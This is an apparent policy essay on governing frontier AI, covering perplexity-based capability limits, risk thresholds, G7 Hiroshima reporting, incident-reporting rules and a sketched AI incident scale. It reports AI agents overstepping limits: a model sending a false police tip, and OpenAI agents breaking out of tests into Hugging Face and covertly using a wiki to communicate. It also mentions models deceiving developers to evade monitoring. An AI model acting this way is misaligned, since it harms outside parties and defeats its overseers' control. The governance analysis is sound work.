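On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what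 models do. Altman and Brockman didn't specify where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considered this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Perplexity is easy to measure and isn't limited to a fixed set of questions, as an exam is. But it is a strange way to measure ability "relative to people". Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, so human performance is not a useful baseline for measuring gains in perplexity.

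Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 per token, and another divides it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. The first has the lower perplexity, 7.4 against 11.0, but the second predicted the passage better, because its total loss is 480 and the first model's is 500. Dividing total loss by the number of characters solves this, provided both companies use the same secret text.

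A more serious objection came from Anthropic's chief science officer on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed Pachocki's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. But pretraining loss doesn't register anything a model learns in the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

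| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. OpenAI's own graph has the same weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, already raised this problem with laws that assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs.

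Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would give zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that change, but might miss a subtler one.

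A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that companies could meanwhile keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit were later lifted or broken, they could apply all of those methods at once.

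In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models did overall (range 35% to 75%). If so, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress, though Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap if a reasonable third party runs it, because a slower pace gives more time and companies could add other limits later.

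That is a case for slowing AI down, which is a different aim from keeping a particular risk below an agreed level. Nobody has worked out how many deaths a given perplexity corresponds to. In a risk standard, perplexity would work better as an early warning, alongside the measures that 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan wants to add: overall ability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An unusually large improvement in perplexity would trigger a full assessment.

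The other half of OpenAI's proposal, demonstrating safeguards, is also difficult. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy commercial pressure to approve. Westover also compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. These arguments support setting some limits that take effect early and don't depend on anyone's argument that a model is safe.

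### Who may set the limit

AI companies currently decide how much risk is acceptable. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledges that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for these risks. They can revise a threshold within weeks. But a company receives the income from a release while other people bear much of the harm, so it will tend to accept more risk than those people would. Competition makes this worse. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve AI that improves itself, and that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

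The companies now want governments to take over part of the decision. Lehane calls for compulsory national rules and compatible international ones on when development should slow or stop. Microsoft wants governments to set graduated limits on AI that carries out AI research by itself, and to have legal authority in advance to restrict computing power if other abilities become too dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. As listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement. An elected government has a much better claim than a company to decide what risks its citizens should bear. It can leave estimating those risks to scientists, as in food safety.

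Governments will weigh the same risk differently. A hypothetical AI medical adviser might save 500 lives a year in a country with few doctors and 20 in a country with many. If criminals' misuse of the same model killed 50 people a year in each country, allowing it would save lives overall in the first and lose lives overall in the second. A single worldwide limit would be wrong for at least one of them.

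This reasoning fails when the harm crosses borders. If the misuse could start an epidemic, the first country's decision would put people in the second at risk without giving them any of the benefit. The same is true of a model with downloadable weights, which no country can keep within its borders. An international limit is justified in these cases, even though it would be slow to negotiate and the most reluctant government could weaken it.

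Britain's approach to industrial risks would allow for both international and national limits. Its Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, taking benefits and costs into account. For AI, countries could agree on the upper limit for epidemics and loss of control, and each could decide what to require below it. Each country could set both limits for fraud and other mostly domestic harms.

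Even an agreed upper limit would be hard to apply. If governments accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI would cause a major epidemic, and 100 capable models were in use, each model's equal share would be one in a million. Righetti estimated that in a single scenario, in which AI helped many more people make a virus, the annual chance of a major epidemic would rise by 0.85 percentage points, which is 85 times the limit for all the models together. That estimate is far too uncertain to prove that a given model breaks the limit, and no test could confirm that a model stays within its one-in-a-million share.

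For such risks, drafters could follow aviation's treatment of software and set requirements that don't depend on a calculated probability. A developer would have to show that no single safeguard failure could lead to a catastrophe, for example by having testers switch off each safeguard in turn and attack the rest. If the model then gave a novice the missing steps for making a pathogen, the developer couldn't release it, however rarely the developer expected the switched-off safeguard to fail.

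## Collecting comparable reports and incident records

Once a standard sets a limit, outsiders need a way to check whether developers stay within it. They can read developers' reports on their own practices and study records of what has gone wrong. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* explains that the G7's 2023 code of conduct called for both, asking developers to publish their systems' capabilities and limitations and to share information about incidents with other companies, governments, researchers and the public. The G7 now has a working system for developers' reports, but by October 2026 its ministers had only identified a need for a coordinated approach to incidents.

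### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The code included no way to see who was following it. After the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7 called on the OECD to develop a way of monitoring how companies applied the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, the date given in the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

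The main independent study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), describes the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) questionnaire, which has 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, publishing information about AI systems, company governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Organisations that develop or use advanced AI can choose to fill it in, and the OECD publishes their answers under their names.

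Counts of the first-round reports differ because more kept arriving. The OECD published 19 in spring 2025, and its analysis that September, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered 20. Bogen and colleagues studied 24, and a 25th arrived at the end of December.

In 2026 the OECD revised the questionnaire. Version 2.0 keeps the seven themes, adds questions on AI agents, and combines tick boxes with written answers. It also separates model developers, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI, so each can focus on the questions relevant to it. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 31 reports between June and September 2026.

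| | 2025 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 31 |
| Countries with the most | Japan 9, United States 7 | France 9, Japan 7, United States 6 |
| Large AI developers that reported | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Large AI developers that didn't | Cohere, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI | Amazon, Meta, Mistral AI, xAI |
| Format | Mostly open questions | Tick boxes and written answers |

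France had no reports in the first round and nine in the second, which it hosted as G7 president. Many of the new participants are small firms or companies that only use AI. The list also includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, so the rise from 25 to 31 reports doesn't mean the public knows more about frontier models.

Chinese developers are missing for a different reason from Meta and xAI. The first version was open only to organisations based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation, and China is none of these.

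More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 when it opened in May, according to the OECD (2026). Only about 20 of them were among the 31. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but were not yet on the OECD's public list in mid-November. They may still report in time for the next analysis, which will include all reports received by 15 January 2027.

### What the answers tell a reader

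The first question in the 2025 version was how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers only by referring readers to a section of the company's website. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in several paragraphs, classifying risks as acceptable, needing mitigation or unacceptable. OpenAI refers to "defined risk thresholds" but gives no figures for them. A reader can't tell from these two answers which company would accept more risk.

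The same section included a yes-or-no question about whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Both companies answered yes. Their answers are easy to compare but almost useless, because a company that reads one incident report a year could give the same answer as one that reads a thousand.

Bogen and colleagues found similar problems across the 24 reports they studied, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. About a third relied heavily on links to pages that can change, so someone who reads a report in 2027 may not see what the company said in 2025. Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out, and they rarely gave error rates or test results.

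The OECD states that it doesn't review or verify the answers before publication, and that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code of conduct.

The tick boxes in version 2.0 at least let readers count the organisations' answers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying agents' risks, and 16 described how they manage those risks over an agent's life. Only eight assessed the whole system, including its tools, memory and connections to other software. This helps anyone drafting a standard, because it shows that most organisations probably still assess the model alone, which is the weaker practice for an agent.

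But two developers could both tick a box for testing before release, even if one gave two people a week and the other gave fifty people three months. A standard could include a few figures next to each box, such as staff days spent attacking the safeguards and the number of models tested and incidents found. Developers should also state whether each practice is in use or only planned, and whether an outsider has checked it. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures and information about audits, though they warn that asking for too much detail could discourage small companies.

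Some of this would take companies little extra work. The French AI safety centre CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those align at least partly. That is about 46% of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58), so a company that follows the EU rules can reuse a good deal of its evidence. Everyone else benefits because Hiroshima reports are public.

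### The case for voluntary reports

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants. Many said that writing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because it made departments agree on who did what and what their terms meant, according to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Companies that sell to other businesses also used their reports to inform clients. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce sees a common framework as an answer to rules that define risk differently from country to country.

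These benefits are plausible, but the evidence comes from organisations that chose to take part. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework submitted a report in the first round. Reports also do little to reassure customers who don't know they exist. In a survey of the AI community by Bogen and colleagues, about half of the 110 respondents had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail.

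According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly objected when the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system, arguing that ranking could punish honesty and discourage companies from reporting. Their concern is reasonable for incident reports. If one developer watches all its agents and reports 40 incidents, and another watches hardly any and reports two, ranking them by incident count would put the careless developer first. But without any comparison, a company with excellent practices gains little from describing them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish comparable facts without an overall score and let customers decide which ones matter to them.

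Even a detailed account of a company's practices shows only what is supposed to happen. People need records of failures to find out how well those practices work.

### How the nuclear industry rates accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990 so that the public could quickly learn how serious an event was, much as people understand the size of an earthquake from its magnitude. Events too minor for level 1 count as level 0.

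| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anomaly | A minor fault in a safety component, with plenty of protection left |
| 2 | Incident | Forsmark, Sweden, 2006: two of four backup generators failed to start |
| 3 | Serious incident | Vandellòs, Spain, 1989: a fire damaged safety systems |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tokaimura, Japan, 1999: two workers died |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 |
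| 6 | Serious accident | Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986, and Fukushima, 2011 |

Assessors rate an event on three criteria. The first is its effect on people and the environment, based on radiation doses and releases. The second is the state of the barriers and controls inside the facility, which covers damage that stays on the site. The third is *defence in depth*, meaning how many layers of protection were left when the event ended. The final rating is the highest of the three.

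This is why the damage to Three Mile Island's core put it at level 5, although little radiation escaped. At Forsmark nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but the plant had lost some of its protection. Without the third criterion, events like this would hardly appear on the scale, and they are the ones engineers can learn from with the least harm. A near miss can't be rated above level 3, however close it came to disaster.

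Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below, so an event at level 7 is roughly a million times as severe as one at level 1. The step is clearest for releases of radioactive material, where level 5 starts in the hundreds of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity), level 6 in the thousands, and level 7 in the tens of thousands.

One of the scale's faults is that it stops at level 7. In April 2011 Japanese authorities estimated that Fukushima had released 370,000 to 630,000 terabecquerels, compared with about 5.2 million from Chernobyl. Chernobyl's release was 8 to 14 times as large, about one full step on the scale, but both accidents are rated level 7.

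Ratings can also come late. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami. It raised the rating to level 5 on 18 March and to level 7 only on 12 April, although the head of France's nuclear regulator had called the accident a level 6 by 15 March. The April increase came partly from better estimates of the radioactive release and partly because the Japanese regulator, which had rated the reactors separately, now treated them as one accident.

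Each country rates its own accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency passes on the ratings but doesn't decide them, so a government that wants to calm its public can give a low rating at first. The scale's manual also warns against using it to compare safety between countries, because they differ in how many minor events they report, and serious events are too rare for reliable statistics. An AI scale would have the same limitation. It would help people understand a particular event, but a low number of reported incidents would not show that a developer is safe.

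### What counts as an AI incident

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is the nearest thing to an international format for reporting AI incidents. Its 29 criteria include what happened, who suffered what harm, how severe it was, and which AI system was involved. The OECD defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to such harm an "AI hazard". This is closer to what engineers call a near miss than to a hazard in the usual sense, so a standard should use another term.

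The framework gives countries a common form but sets no deadline and doesn't require them to use it. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which relies on news reports and so misses any that journalists haven't found.

Laws on frontier models do have deadlines, but their definitions are narrower.

| | What a developer must report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
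| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | A safety incident as the state's law defines it | 72 hours |

Under the EU Code, the developer must also send an update at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are looser about timing. Providers that discover illegal content or misuse must "promptly" stop it and inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

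In California, an event usually counts as a critical safety incident only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to produce it.

A developer that has to report within two days will often not know what caused the incident, and its first account may be wrong, as Japan's first rating of Fukushima was. The EU's approach of an early report followed by updates handles this well, as long as regulators don't punish developers for correcting honest mistakes.

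### Two developers whose models got out

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The tip ended up in spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

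Anthropic would probably not have had to report this under the EU Code or California's law. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed, and a message in a spam folder is hard to describe as serious harm. The OECD's definition of an AI hazard would fit better, since a false tip about a murder could lead the police to waste time or question an innocent person. But reporting under the OECD's framework is voluntary.

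A deadline alone would not have prevented the delay either. The EU's deadlines start when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that takes 55 days to notice an incident and five more to report it meets a 15-day deadline, while one that notices after five days and reports 55 days later misses it, even though the people affected wait 60 days in both cases. A standard should therefore require three dates for each incident: when it happened, when the developer noticed it, and when the developer told the people affected. An auditor could then see whether a company was slow to notice incidents or to disclose them.

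The third date matters because the deadlines above are for reports to government authorities. This incident affected the Philadelphia police, and a confidential report to a state office in California would not have reached them.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 were more serious. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be undergoing tests broke into Hugging Face. Outside researchers later revealed that OpenAI agents had also taken over part of a German wiki-style site and used it to communicate with each other. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* reports that two anonymous people told Reuters that OpenAI had known about this for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said standards for "when and how we share misalignment incidents" were overdue, and promised a framework within weeks.

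The Hugging Face break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the EU Code would require to be reported within five days. But the EU's rules may not cover the internal model involved. In California, whether the incident must be reported might depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the test they escaped from was "designed" to bring out that behaviour. The wiki incident probably falls below both thresholds, unless the site's owners can show serious damage.

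OpenAI's complaint is therefore partly right. Rules for reporting deaths and disasters already existed, but they barely covered a model that escapes its limits and causes only minor harm. Even without a standard, though, a developer whose agents have taken over part of a website can tell the site's owners.

### Rating an incident on a trial scale

An AI scale could use the same three criteria as the nuclear scale. In the rough sketch below, the financial losses that define each level are ten times those of the previous level, and a near miss can't be rated above level 3.

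| Level | Harm to other people | Control over the system | Safeguards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss under $10,000 | Breaks an instruction but stays inside its test area | Two or more |
| 2 | $10,000 to $100,000 | Acts on an outsider's website without permission | One |
| 3 | $100,000 to $1 million, or a serious injury | Breaks into an outsider's private systems | None |
| 4 | $1 million to $10 million, or 1 to 9 deaths | Copies itself to computers the developer doesn't control | |
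| 5 | $10 million to $100 million, or 10 to 99 deaths | Keeps running despite the developer's attempts to stop it | |
| 6 | $100 million to $1 billion, or 100 to 999 deaths | | |
| 7 | More than $1 billion, or at least 1,000 deaths | | |

The harm from the false tip in Philadelphia, for example, was at level 1 at most. For control, one assessor might choose level 2 because Claude acted on a police website without permission. Another might choose level 1 because the police invite anyone to send tips, so Claude abused an open form without getting past any barrier.

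They would disagree more about safeguards. The tip ended up in spam, so an assessor could argue that one safeguard, the police's, held, which gives level 2. If only the developer's safeguards count, the rating is level 3, because none of them stopped the tip. The final rating is the highest of the three scores, so it would be 2 or 3 depending on whose safeguards count, and no written rule settles that. Counting only the developer's seems right, because otherwise a company would get a better rating when its victims protect themselves well.

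A drawback of that choice is that a false tip nobody acted on could get the same rating as an intrusion into a company's private systems, since the break-in at Hugging Face would also reach level 3 under control. Publishing all three scores would help, because readers could see from the tip's scores of 1, 2 and 3 that hardly any harm had occurred but that the developer's protection had failed completely.

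Assessors would also have to decide whether to count related events as one incident or several. Anthropic's disclosure covered unintended actions on several websites. Each might be rated minor on its own, but a common cause could justify a single, higher rating, as it did for the reactors at Fukushima. A standard could group events that share a cause and require the developer to list each one, so that nobody could hide a pattern by reporting its events separately or make a single fault look like dozens.

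The first column also contains a moral judgement, because the sketch treats one death as comparable to a loss of $1 million to $10 million. California's law puts more than 50 deaths alongside more than $1 billion in damage, or about $20 million per death. On the sketched scale, 51 deaths would be at level 5 and a loss just over $1 billion at level 7. Governments should settle how to weigh deaths against financial losses before an accident, when nobody yet knows whose rating the choice will affect.

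Before adopting any scale, the drafters could give 20 written incident files to ten assessors in different countries and see how often their ratings match. They could rewrite any rule that causes repeated disagreements of two levels or more. For real incidents, the developer could propose a provisional rating within a few days, and a government institute could confirm or change it within a month. The developer, whose reputation is at stake, would then not make the final decision.

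Developers will also need a reason to report near misses, which outsiders may never discover. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff in the United States have been able to report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report within ten days. An AI version could offer similar protection for near misses that a developer reports quickly. That protection should not cover an incident that has already affected someone else's website, because the site's owner needs to know which company's agents were responsible.

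## Choosing who writes the standard

Somebody has to make these choices, including how much financial damage should count the same as one death, and write them down. A committee from sixty countries would take years and might agree only on the weakest version. Three large AI companies could finish in months, but few governments would want to rely on rules the companies wrote for themselves.

### Three groups of countries

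*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could write standards for frontier models. It rates each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work, and how much technical expertise it has.

| Group | Speed | Acceptance | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
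| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, including the whole G7 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The members of ISO and IEC's AI subcommittee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

These ratings are judgements, and two are doubtful. The US and China would work at medium speed only if both governments wanted an agreement. ISO and IEC are rated low on expertise because the national standards bodies are generalists, but companies send their own specialists to the meetings. OpenAI, for example, takes part in the AI subcommittee. Much of the available expertise therefore belongs to the companies that will have to follow the standard, so drafters should also judge each possible author on independence from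 developers.

The groups could also work in sequence, with a small group writing a text quickly and then submitting it to ISO and IEC, where more countries could amend and adopt it. The UK's AI Security Institute is already preparing for this by writing best practice that could later be used in formal standards. Most government AI institutes would need more staff and a wider mandate to do the same.

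### How ISO and IEC write a standard

ISO and IEC are private organisations, each with one member body per country. A government AI institute can't join separately, but it can advise its country's member body or ask that body to nominate the institute's experts. In August 2024 the two organisations' joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, had 39 participating members, which are expected to vote, and 26 observers. A full international standard normally goes through six stages, which ISO sets out in its guide to voting.

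| Stage | What happens | Who has to agree | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member suggests a topic | A majority of participating members, at least five of which must offer experts | 3 months |
| Preparation | A working group writes drafts | The group's experts, by consensus | Often a year or more |
| Committee | Participating members comment on the draft | The committee, by consensus | 2 to 4 months per draft |
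| Enquiry | All member countries can comment and vote | Two thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 3 months |
| Approval | All member countries vote yes or no on the final text | The same majorities as at enquiry | 2 months |
| Publication | The central office publishes the text | Nobody | A few weeks |

A proposal needs a simple majority under ISO's guide but two thirds under more recent rules. The three ballots take eight months, but the whole process usually takes about three years because the experts also have to write the drafts and answer hundreds of comments. The committee can skip the approval ballot if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes.

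Suppose 36 of the AI subcommittee's participating members vote on a draft, along with 14 other countries, and nobody abstains. The draft passes if at least 24 of the 36 vote for it and no more than 12 of the 50 countries vote against it. Any 13 participating members can therefore block it. The G7's seven countries would need 17 allies to pass a standard and six to block one.

The working group has much of the influence, because later stages mostly amend what its experts wrote. Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), experts whom a country appoints "act in a personal capacity" and don't officially represent that country. But an engineer who works for an AI developer still depends on it for a salary. A committee can limit how many experts each country appoints, which stops one country from dominating the group. A company with offices in ten countries could still seek an appointment from each, so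 a limit per employer would work better.

### What the AI subcommittee has produced

By August 2024 the subcommittee had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more. Their subjects include vocabulary, the robustness of neural networks and guidance on managing risk. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, from December 2023, which sets requirements for an organisation's *AI management system*. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct its faults. An outside firm can certify that it does these things. Two related standards followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals and society, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the firms that issue the certificates.

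A certificate of this kind is evidence about the organisation, not about any particular model. A hotel with an equivalent certificate for hot water would have a written policy, a manager in charge of the boiler and temperature records, but its taps could still run at 65°C if the hotel had decided that this was acceptable. Similarly, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. It includes no test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and it sets no limit on test results. Two certified developers could therefore test the same model and reach opposite decisions about releasing it.

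A management-system standard is still useful. Auditors can rely on a developer's records only if the developer has a dependable way of keeping them, and someone must be responsible for sending incident reports.

Companies are trying to make it easier to check whether such standards are met. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors, so that a company building an application on a model can reuse existing evidence about that model. This could avoid much duplicate work, but the assessors would still need a limit on risk from another source.

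### Europe's slow committee and its fast code

The EU has tried two ways of writing detailed AI rules. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee missed the deadline of 30 April 2025.

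The committee couldn't just adopt ISO's texts, because ISO/IEC 23894 lets an organisation assess risks to whatever objectives it chooses, while the AI Act requires organisations to consider other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee also started work before legislators had finished the Act. Its members had reason to argue over every sentence, because following the finished standards will give companies a legal advantage.

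The first of these drafts, on quality management, reached public enquiry only in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a draft that passed its enquiry to be published without another vote. The new target for the main standards was the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half after the original deadline. The EU has postponed many of the high-risk duties to December 2027, partly because companies didn't have the standards they needed.

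The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI took just over nine months to write, from the opening meeting on 30 September 2024 to publication on 10 July 2025. The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, including Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, researchers, civil society groups and copyright holders. They worked in four groups and commented on three drafts, but they didn't vote. The chairs decided what to change, and the Commission and member states then judged whether the result was adequate.

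This explains most of the difference in speed. A chair could hear an objection, reject it and move on, while in an ISO committee the same objection could hold up a draft for months. Even so, the Code missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks.

About 25 companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that the largest developers got separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to make their case in large online meetings. Human rights groups lost the argument over which risks every developer must assess.

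The chairs needed those workshops because only developers know how they test their unreleased models. Publishing full minutes would have let everyone else see what the developers asked for and whether they got it. With that change, the Code's procedure is probably the best one available for a standard on frontier models. But it depends on a public authority, the Commission, to appoint the chairs and approve their work, and the G7 has no equivalent body.

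### Three ideas from one lunch

AI executives offered the G7 alternatives over lunch at the Evian summit on 17 June 2026. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, asking for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies. Altman suggested an international forum, possibly under US leadership, that could set global standards for advanced models. According to Semafor, Lehane told reporters afterwards that such standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models. The offer was attractive to leaders whose countries had just lost access to Anthropic's best models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018.

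Brookings recommends accepting the companies' offer, but it wants governments and civil society to help write the standards and compliance to be compulsory. It also wants the standards to cover competition, for example whether smaller developers can get computing power. A standard on risk assessment should not cover competition, because a committee that can judge a pathogen test has no special knowledge of market power, and adding the subject would give the companies another reason to delay.

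### The Financial Stability Board

Carney's comparison suggests a different kind of body from the one Hassabis wants, because the Financial Stability Board writes few detailed rules itself. It looks for dangers in the global financial system, checks whether existing rules cover them, and coordinates the specialist bodies, such as the Basel Committee, that write new rules. It then monitors whether countries apply the rules.

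The Financial Stability Board's members come from international bodies and from finance ministries, central banks and supervisory authorities in the G20 countries and four other financial centres: Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. The Board's *Work of the FSB* explains that the people who agree on a policy therefore have the authority to carry it out. But no treaty binds them, and *About the FSB* describes the Board's method as "moral suasion and peer pressure". Members promise to apply international financial standards, disclose how far they do so, and let other members review them periodically. They decide by consensus, according to the Board's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, so a reluctant government can delay a decision.

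An AI version might notice, for example, that no standard covers agents that work unsupervised for several days. It could ask the International Network to write a test method and ISO to write a reporting format, both within a year. A year after that, it could publish a list of the members that had used them. This would suit the G7, which already has four groups working on parts of the problem but nobody to divide the work.

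The comparison with the Financial Stability Board is imperfect because all of its members have banks to supervise and an authority with legal power over them, whereas most countries have no frontier developer and few have an authority that can demand anything from one abroad. Peer reviews would put pressure mainly on the United States and China, which are also the two governments best able to ignore it.

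Governments have not yet created such a body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU and 21 countries asked on 22 September for international oversight of the most advanced models. The high-level group that the French presidency suggested in October would be a small step towards Carney's idea, but it is still one of several options. Only two G7 governments support the Paris declaration of November.

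### A regulator that its members pay for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of 14 July, Hassabis develops his own proposal, a US standards body funded mostly by industry, with a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would choose benchmarks, and models that scored above a certain level would count as frontier models. Developers would at first volunteer these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

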